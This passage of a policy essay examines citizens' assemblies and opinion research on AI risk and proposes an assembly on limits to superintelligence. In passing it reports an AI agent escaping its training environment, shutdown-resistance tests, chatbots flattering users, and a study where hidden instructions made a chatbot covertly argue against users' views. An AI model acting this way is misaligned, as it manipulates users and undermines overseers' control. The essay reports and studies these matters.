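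Their test of influence was whether a government gave evidence of having used the comments. Officials who failed it did not explain themselves, though they may have changed something without saying so. But the same is true of every nanotechnology exercise that got no official response, and people who submit comments cannot tell whether they were ignored or had an effect that went unreported.

An open call lets in campaigners, companies and people with fringe views, whom the organisers of a mini-public try to keep out. It therefore repeats the weakness of the GM Nation? meetings, where many people arrived with firm positions. Unlike the Swiss assembly, these calls had an official with a policy to write, but that was evidently not enough to produce a reply.

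### Who decided and what changed

The measures of influence that apply to nanotechnology can be put to the AI exercises too.

| Exercise | Who owned the decision | What they promised | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | The county council | To say which proposals it would carry out, and why | The council recognised the work; no law or detailed reply is known |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | Nobody in particular | Only that the organisers would circulate the results | None known |
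| Poll on Colorado's AI act, 2025 | State legislators, who did not commission it | Nothing known | None known |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | Meta | That the findings would inform its decisions | Meta credits it with user notifications and its approach to personalisation |
| Meta forum on wearables, 2025 | Meta | The same | None known |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Six companies | Nothing specific | None known |
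| Three open calls, 2023–2024 | National governments | To take comments | Little sign that officials used them |

Only Meta claims a concrete effect. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the company credits the results with shaping some of its "most foundational choices" in designing these products. The forum's 1,545 participants wanted to control how far a chatbot personalises its answers and to see what data it was using, and Meta says this guided features such as notifications. A company can act on such a finding within months and without anyone's permission, so the link between the public and the decision is more direct than any government has managed. But only Meta knows what it would have done otherwise, and its engineers could easily have thought of notifications without the forum. The nanomedicine dialogue left the same doubt, because in both cases nobody published the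 plan that existed beforehand.

Cohere's response to the forum on agents is an example of a sponsor citing an exercise in support of what it was already doing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* quotes Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, as saying that the public's views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". That may be true, but it also means that Cohere did not have to change anything in response.

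A better test would be how the sponsor responds to a result that goes against its interests. Nearly three-quarters of the American participants ended up opposing glasses that record without being prompted, a feature that a company selling AI glasses might well want to offer. If Meta drops or restricts the feature and cites the forum, the public will have had some influence, but if Meta releases it without comment, the forum will look more like market research.

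### The subject that nobody has put to a panel

None of the 11 AI topics on Stanford's list is catastrophic risk or loss of control. One is labelled "Frontier AI; AI wearables", but frontier AI was only a term in the briefing, and the proposals in the published results are about glasses and the data people share.

People do want this subject addressed. In the Swiss survey, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than were worried about job losses. When people chose up to two priorities for national policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21 per cent of the votes, level with ethics and transparency and behind only privacy. The assembly chose its own issues but made no proposal on this one. The closest it came was in its preamble, which uses the phrase "good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on how far AI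 systems can decide for themselves.

The choice of speakers may partly explain this. According to the organisers, the introductory lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs and open models, and the politicians talked about digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. People can hardly write a proposal on how to test whether a system would resist being switched off if nobody has told them that such tests exist. Members may also have heard enough about such risks but decided that jobs and copyright were more pressing, or that a country the size of Switzerland could do little about the rest.

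The other reason is who sponsors these events. Snohomish County can choose its own software but has no power over the companies that build the most advanced models, and Youngblood's team limited members to what the county controls. Meta asked about its own products. Exercises closer to a decision have had narrower subjects, a trade-off that Gavelin and colleagues described in 2007. A panel on catastrophic risk would need a sponsor with authority over the developers, such as a national government or a group of governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026.

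Even so, panels that never discussed the subject have expressed relevant views. The Snohomish members wanted humans to make final decisions, the Swiss members wanted AI systems to have limited autonomy, and participants in the forum on agents wanted to approve an action before the system completed it. These preferences were consistent across three quite different settings. But the participants were thinking of emails, purchases and official decisions, and nobody asked them what they would give up to keep control, such as faster medical research or a lead over a rival country.

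The American call for comment on model weights came closest to addressing AI risk, because it concerned "dual-use" models, which might be used for dangerous purposes. Of the 326 responses, 241 came from individuals. A third of these were anonymous, and the anonymous respondents argued strongly for open release. The respondents were volunteers with a stake or an interest in the answer, and no randomly chosen group has yet considered the same question.

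## How framing affects stated views of AI risk

No mini-public has taken up catastrophic risk from AI, so the best clues to how one would respond come from polls and short experiments. The nanotechnology experiments may be a poor guide, because 92 per cent of one of Dan Kahan's samples had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. More than a billion people now use AI, and Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 95 per cent of American adults had heard at least a little about it. Both figures include people who had heard "a little", which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots.

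### How settled opinion is

People without a real opinion tend to give different answers when the options change. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, and 16 per cent chose "not sure". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll from that autumn in which hardly anybody was undecided, probably because the question did not offer that choice. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same, at 64 per cent, so most people without a view seem to have ended up under "about right" or "too slow". The majority view of AI's pace is therefore much firmer than early opinion on nanotechnology.

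The national average for concern about AI has also been steady since 2023, but it hides opposite shifts among age groups, as Kahan's team had warned such averages can. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64.

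These figures also count against the familiarity hypothesis, because younger adults use chatbots far more than older adults, yet their worry has grown fastest. Overall opinion has also shifted on some questions. For example, the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in a year, to 55 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

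Party differences on AI are recent. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), using an October 2025 survey, still described AI as "not a polarized issue". By September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans thought its risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Pew and YouGov asked different questions, so some of this gap may have existed earlier. Asking the same question over time gives better evidence of change. The first row below comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and the other two from Gottfried and colleagues.

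| View | Democrats, 2024 → 2026 | Republicans, 2024 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 56% → 44% | 45% → 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 54% → 74% | 70% → 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% → 65% | 60% → 53% |

The parties swapped places on the first two questions, while overall confidence in AI stayed at about 46 per cent. Between the surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI development. This looks like the effect Kahan's team produced in the laboratory by swapping experts, but the surveys cannot prove it, because Democrats may have been reacting to what the new government did and not simply to who was in charge.

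There is more agreement on the goal. About eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control, Ortutay and Sanders report. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, though people worried more about humans using AI to harm one another. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulation varied with whether people saw AI as a high risk, but not with their political ideology. A cross-party group in the United States could probably agree that humans should stay in control, but would probably split over which institution to trust with the job.

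### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

Some critics say that debate about catastrophic risk distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

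The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These shifts are small, though slightly larger relative to the scale than the differences between Kahan's four newspaper stories. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The only sign of a drop came in the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and in the larger third experiment readers of those headlines gave ratings 0.11 points higher. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

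This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. But participants rated each risk separately and could call all of them serious, whereas a panel with two weekends has to choose what to discuss. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments do not show whether institutions, funders and regulators are distracted. The fieldwork also predates the partisan shift, so the same headlines might now divide readers, though they did not in 2024.

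### Jobs, children and weapons

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four, drawn from a pool of 18 with three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and scored poorly with nearly every group, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

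Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect with dangers nobody has experienced. Their ranking of themes is plausible, but it supports less than they claim. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and their method measures which messages people prefer, not whether any message changed a view of AI, so a theme that ranked last could still persuade. Each theme also had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can lower a whole theme's average, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health.

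A message about job losses may be less politically neutral than campaigners hope. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 per cent of employed Democrats and 32 per cent of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. It is unclear whether a text about job losses would widen or narrow that gap.

The national-security frame is the least understood. *Beyond Killer Robots*, a nine-country survey published in 2026, found that people who saw AI as risky were more likely to support its military use, contrary to its hypothesis. One suggested explanation is a security dilemma, in which people who think a technology is dangerous want their own side to have it. If that is right, a briefing that presents AI as a danger in the hands of a rival state could turn worry into support for building it faster, the opposite of what a warning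 about extinction is meant to do. Trump has cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down. However, the survey did not test framing, and no 2026 experiment appears to have compared catastrophic, economic and national-security versions of the same message.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

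The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one.

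| Heard about the topic before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers started with much the same estimates as everyone else, so the differences between the groups emerged during the evening. Newcomers' confidence also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. Kestin and Soares take the rising confidence as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. They may be right, but hearing mainly one side for an hour can also make people more certain without making them better informed.

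Before the talk, 93 per cent of participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only four of the 89 participants were undergraduates. The group's initial median estimate of the risk was 50 per cent, ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers' question did not tell them to assume that companies would go unimpeded.

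Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided because Kestin raised objections, such as whether models trained on human writing might grasp human values better. But nobody on the platform argued the opposite case, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey paper. There was no control group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. The result is weak evidence of what a balanced panel would conclude. Its most useful finding is that people new to the subject changed their views most, since a randomly chosen panel would include many more of them.

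### When AI does the briefing

Everyone on a nanotechnology panel got roughly the same briefing. An organiser can now have a chatbot explain the subject to each participant separately, in different words each time, which makes any slant harder to spot. When the subject is AI risk, the chatbot is also an example of the technology being discussed, and its maker has a stake in what participants conclude.

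Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a slanted chatbot changes people's political views in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used the unaltered chatbot, and one of them ended the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

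Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, within the margin of error, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to raise the subject, and 40 per cent of its users never saw it mentioned. More exposure made little difference, since people whose earlier chats offered more openings saw the argument more often but changed their minds no more than others. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and said they were less keen to keep using it.

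This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but a panel resembles the open conversation more than the covert one. Organisers pay participants and give them time to discuss a set topic. In a smaller test that comes closer to a panel briefing, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted opinion about half as much, in standardised units, as the open argument over basic income did, and roughly 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later. Organisers who let a chatbot brief their panel should expect similar effects if its account is slanted, even unintentionally.

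People are supposed to learn from a briefing, so influence is not always a fault. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a chatbot's influence by whether it changes people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did on the same proposals. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each discussed one of 12 topics with one of six chatbots, for ten minutes on average, while a control group chatted about travel. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in four earlier deliberative polls, and the six chatbots had very similar effects.

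One difference was that the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chatbots flatter their users and strangers from the other party do not, but they did not test this. The result suggests that group discussion matters when people start out divided by party, although the studies of American students had made it look unnecessary.

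The benchmark measures resemblance to a deliberative poll, not accuracy or fairness. If organisers slanted a poll's briefing, a chatbot with the same slant would score well. About half of the proposals come from the 2023 forum on chatbots that Meta sponsored, so the benchmark partly reflects a company's choice of questions. None of the proposals concerns catastrophic risk, and the six models date from 2025.

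AI can also run the discussion. Gelauff and colleagues report a Finnish trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on Stanford's automated platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, and a trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. The topics were drugs, motoring taxes and farm policy. But the software can affect what people talk about. It prompts quiet participants with arguments that their group has neglected, and researchers have used language models to merge the groups' questions into a short list for the experts. The organisers vet the arguments beforehand, but nobody vets the questions, and merging could lose an unusual one, like the Tempe panellist's about medicinal plants.

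### Which effects carry over

| Effect found with nanotechnology | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| A short text shifts stated risk slightly | Yes, for headlines about extinction |
| Emphasising one use changes opinion of the whole technology | Untested; the message tests ranked appeal |
| People follow a messenger who seems to share their values | Probably, judging by the parties' reversal on trust, but no experiment on AI risk has tested it |
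| Balanced information divides people by their values | Untested for AI risk |

The most important gap is in the last row. A panel on AI risk would give balanced information to people who, unlike Kahan's participants, already use the technology and increasingly take sides on whom to trust with it. Their views of the danger may be harder to change than views of nanotechnology were, and they may divide more easily.

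## How deliberation on AI risk could avoid the earlier failures

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in 2023 that people planning public discussion of AI should learn from nanotechnology. They work at Arizona State University, which ran the 2008 forum on human enhancement, and they credit nanotechnology's fairly calm history partly to scientists, officials and critics who began talking to one another early. Inga Ulnicane and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that calls for wider participation in governing AI closely resemble those made about earlier technologies.

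Early public discussion may have helped prevent conflict over nanotechnology, but a more mundane explanation is that most people never heard enough about it to fight over it. AI is too widely known to have that protection.

### Where the comparison fails

Nanotechnology's main products were decades away, so spending a year on a dialogue did little harm. AI is moving much faster. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, says those companies think they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw a real risk that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. A citizens' assembly often takes most of a year, and by then companies would have replaced the models described in the opening briefing.

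Nanotechnology was spread across thousands of laboratories and products, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI. That makes AI easier to steer, because a promise from four or five firms would cover most of the field. But those firms also hold the evidence about its risks. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An evaluator in that position would have to ask a public panel to accept its conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

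Companies can choose to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. A panel could use those figures, but it would need someone other than Anthropic to explain them.

Governments competed over nanotechnology mainly to benefit industry, but they also see AI as a source of military power, which makes each of them reluctant to slow down first. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Companies can also move to wherever the rules are loosest. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists this problem, which it calls jurisdictional arbitrage, among the unprecedented challenges of AI.

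Experts also disagree more about AI risk than they did about nanotechnology. Most nanoscientists dismissed grey goo, so a facilitator could reasonably move a panel on to something else. On AI, informed estimates of the chance of extinction or something similar run from a few per cent to more than half. A panel can't settle that number, but it can say what precautions it would want if the chance were one in a thousand, one in a hundred or one in ten. This separates the members' values from the factual dispute. Officials could then pick whichever probability supports the policy they already wanted, so they should have to state their own estimate when they reply to the panel.

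The last difference is the one that most limits the 2008 nanomedicine dialogue as a model for AI. EPSRC had a budget and a set date and could act on the advice by itself, whereas no company, government or international body can set the pace of AI for everyone.

### The proposals and their critics

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from that last problem. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They describe a race between companies within a race between the United States and China, and say that each keeps the other going. American companies and officials resist binding rules, arguing that such rules would let China win.

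They compare both races to a stag hunt. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. All would rather share the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will. If AI is like this, the players will slow down without being forced, provided each has good reason to believe that the others are keeping their word. That takes verification and a witness they all trust. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

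The argument works only if every player prefers a shared slowdown to winning alone. A government that would rather lead, even at some risk, is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A trusted witness doesn't change what such a government wants, and Trump's remark suggests that his government is one. Landemore and Tang think a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. That is persuasive to someone who thinks ruin is fairly likely, but the players disagree about how likely it is.

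Independence also has drawbacks. No government is obliged to answer an independent assembly, and NanoJury UK never received a reply. A hundred lay people cannot inspect a data centre, so they would depend on the evaluators for the facts. A government that distrusted the evaluators would then have little reason to trust the assembly.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had suggested a faster route the month before. AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from the technology and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one could later ratify or replace it.

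Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity as a whole, that models often express more extreme values than the average person in international surveys, and that no court could enforce the result. The companies' conflict of interest seems worse than any of these problems. They would ask the questions and summarise the answers in a discussion about how far to restrain those same companies, and the experiments on persuasion show how much a single slanted conversation can sway people.

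AI companies' record on public deliberation is not encouraging. OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a process for this. Its 2023 programme on the subject funded ten teams. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Anthropic trained a model on principles that it gathered with the help of roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023, but wrote its January 2026 "constitution" for Claude with its own staff and a few outside experts.

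Landemore and John Tasioulas had earlier proposed adding a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the board with one, according to Democracy Without Borders. The assembly would have had real authority, but only over one company with several close rivals.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a more modest campaign to feed community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international talks. The obvious place is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 together with a scientific panel (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue in July 2026. One model it could use is the "deliberative review" in *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) by Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat. In this model, regional panels meet before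 a summit and send delegates to it.

A seat at the talks is achievable because it threatens nobody, but for the same reason it may not matter much. The Dialogue exists to build agreement between countries and cannot compel companies to act. Like the European SYNENERGENE project on synthetic biology, it could meet its aims without any institution changing course. Several of the campaign's supporters are organisations that run assemblies for a living, so they have some interest in more being held.

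The standing British assembly proposed in the University of Edinburgh report would at least be quicker to consult, because organisers would not have to recruit and train a new panel each time. Long-serving members would pick up the habits and assumptions of the officials around them, so some would need replacing every few months. The assembly would also need a steady supply of real decisions, and no minister has offered it any.

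Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks. Citizens' assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to working out why an AI system failed, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to secret information. Officials have to choose the response in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits in advance on what they may do.

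This is the most useful of the proposals for a designer, and it addresses much of the problem of speed. But values and diagnosis are harder to separate than Xiyue suggests, because whoever describes an incident largely determines what response seems proportionate. The assembly would also need to see at least some of the secrets to review officials' conduct.

Other critics doubt the whole approach. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation, and should look instead at the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A mini-public disbands after a few weekends, while a trade union or a campaign group can keep up the pressure for years. It is also fair to ask what an assembly would add to existing polls. Hendrix counts five national polls in 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans thought AI was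 moving too fast or should slow down. The government knew that and rejected a slowdown anyway. An assembly cannot make a government willing to act, but it could show what conditions people would set and what they would give up to get them, which the polls do not.

### Repairing the design

An organiser should start from a decision that somebody will make by a known date. Companies make many AI decisions internally and too quickly for this. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. No panel could have met in time to influence either choice, but one could help write the rule that governs later choices of this kind. This would narrow the discussion, and Jasber Singh's objection would still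 apply, because a panel that writes rules for building something has already partly accepted that somebody should build it. The organiser can answer this objection only by including "nobody should build it" among the panel's options.

To stop sponsors from controlling the question, an oversight panel representing rival interests should approve it, and members should be able to amend it and call some of the witnesses. This takes at least an extra weekend, and sponsors may lose interest if they can't predict the subject. There is strong evidence against giving members complete freedom, since the Halifax jurors chose crime and the Swiss assembly chose jobs and copyright over loss of control. A reasonable compromise is to fix the subject and leave members free to reject its assumptions.

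Deliberation on a vague subject needs particular cases. The nanotechnology groups had to imagine the future, but AI incidents have already happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was training. Members could decide what the company should have had to tell the government, and how soon. Cases also sway people, as the magnetic cage and the heart-attack call probably did, so an organiser needs to include some in which caution does harm, such as a delayed medicine. Even a balanced set will favour dangers that resemble past ones, whereas the people who worry most about AI fear something that has never happened and that no past incident can represent.

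If people judge an argument by the sort of person who makes it, each position needs advocates with contrasting values. Finding them takes work, and critics could fairly object that the resulting panel is artificial, since experts are not spread evenly across the political spectrum. Organisers can make it less artificial by choosing only people who have already defended their position in public.

Improving recruitment is mostly a matter of spending more money. Home visits, higher pay and childcare would bring in more of the people who ignore an invitation letter, as most recipients did in Switzerland. The draw should also balance members by how they vote and by their existing views of AI, because Americans now divide by party over whom to trust with AI. Quotas cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and even a balanced sample leaves out the campaigners and employees who know the subject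 best. Those people should serve as witnesses and on the oversight panel.

Sponsors could reduce the risk of recommendations going unanswered by signing a promise, before recruitment starts, to respond to each one by a fixed date. Sponsors dislike this because they must commit before they know what the recommendations will be. The promise is also weak on its own. Snohomish County's council made a similar one, and no itemised reply is known. Officials could also keep the promise while rejecting every recommendation. Making the recommendations binding would prevent that, but it would let a few dozen unelected people, whom nobody can remove, make law. A better safeguard is for the decision-maker to write down its intentions before the deliberation, so that everyone can later see whether they changed.

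### An assembly on limits to superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal that suits an assembly unusually well. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They did say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026) thought the proposal amounted to having no limits.

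Specialists should decide how to measure AI progress, since lay people have no advantage there. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lay people can decide what a company must prove before it goes further, who should check the proof, what should happen if the company goes ahead without it, and whether there is a point that nobody should pass.

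The wording of the question could decide a good deal before anyone met.

| Question | What it takes for granted | Where it would probably lead |
|---|---|---|
| How should limits on superintelligence rise as safeguards improve? | Companies will build it, and safeguards will improve | A timetable for raising the limits |
| Should companies stop building AI that could escape human control? | The danger is real, and stopping is possible | A large vote to stop, with little about what that would cost |
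| How can Britain and its allies keep control of AI without falling behind China? | China will not stop | Loose limits, or limits that start only when China accepts them |

The wording in the top row is close to OpenAI's, and a member who wanted no superintelligence at all could not answer it. The middle question would please campaigners, but polls already show that most Americans want AI kept under human control, so a similar result in Britain would reveal little. The question about China raises a concern that ministers can't ignore, but it presents every safeguard as a disadvantage.

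A neutral wording is hard to write, so the organisers should use all three. They could recruit 150 people, divide them at random into panels of 50 and give each panel a different question, with the same briefing and the same witnesses. Any recommendation that all three panels reached would be hard to blame on the wording, and differences between the panels would roughly show its effect. Nobody ran this comparison on nanotechnology. The comparison would be crude, since two panels of 50 would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more if one forceful member swayed a whole panel. Several hundred other people should answer the same surveys without attending. The British synthetic biology dialogue cost £334,000, so four weekends would probably cost more than £1 million.

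Kahan's experiment suggests having two witnesses argue for each position, one who would appeal to hierarchs and individualists and one who would appeal to egalitarians and communitarians.

| Position | Likely to appeal to hierarchs and individualists | Likely to appeal to egalitarians and communitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits now | A retired general who fears losing command of automated weapons | A trade unionist who fears what a few companies could do with such power |
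| Limits that rise with safeguards | A company's head of security | A consumer-safety campaigner |
| No special limits | A technology investor | A doctor who wants faster treatments for diseases of poor countries |

The organisers should first test short recordings of the witnesses on other people, as Kahan's team did with its invented experts, because their own guesses about how the witnesses will come across may be wrong. An evaluator such as METR should appear separately to explain the evidence and list what companies have refused to release. The second-to-last weekend should have room for any other witnesses the members want to call.

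The choice of who must reply to an assembly is the weakest point of any design. The American government has the most power over the leading companies. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for a federal law on the same day as OpenAI's post, including placing outside evaluators in the companies and limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that state laws should be free to go further but called Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Congress would be the natural body to answer an assembly on this, but an American sponsor is unlikely while the president opposes slowing AI development.

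Britain is a more realistic sponsor. It chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called that day for nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. The prime minister should commit to giving the main reply to the panels. OpenAI should also commit to replying, since it has said that the decision belongs to society, and Anthropic could hardly object to doing the same. If the panels met in February and March 2027 and reported by 30 April, all three replies should be due on 31 July, leaving time to take the results to the other G20 governments.

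Before the panels meet, each of the three should give the independent evaluators a sealed statement of the limits and checks it favours. The evaluators would publish the statements alongside the assembly's report. EPSRC's advisers published no such record in 2008. Companies may refuse, or write something vague enough to fit any outcome, and if they do, the evaluators should say so publicly.

Britain could not make OpenAI accept a limit, and China would not take part. The assembly could still shape what Britain asks for, what conditions it attaches to the AI it buys and regulates, and what two leading companies have to defend in public. Many of the most advanced models might be replaced before July, so the panels should write conditions that apply to any model instead of a figure for the current ones.

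The organisers should publish the tests of failure before they send out any invitations. The exercise would have failed if:

- any of the three replies was late, or skipped a recommendation
- moderators ruled out the view that nobody should build superintelligence
- the people who finished differed from the population by more than 10 points in how they voted or whether they thought AI was moving too fast
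- the three panels agreed on nothing beyond the general wish for human control that polls already show
- by July 2028, no British rule or position in international talks, and no company's safeguards, had departed from the sealed statements in a direction the assembly asked for.

The deliberation would not have failed if the reply rejected most of the recommendations and gave reasons, or if members became more or less worried about AI. Greater trust in AI should not count as a success.
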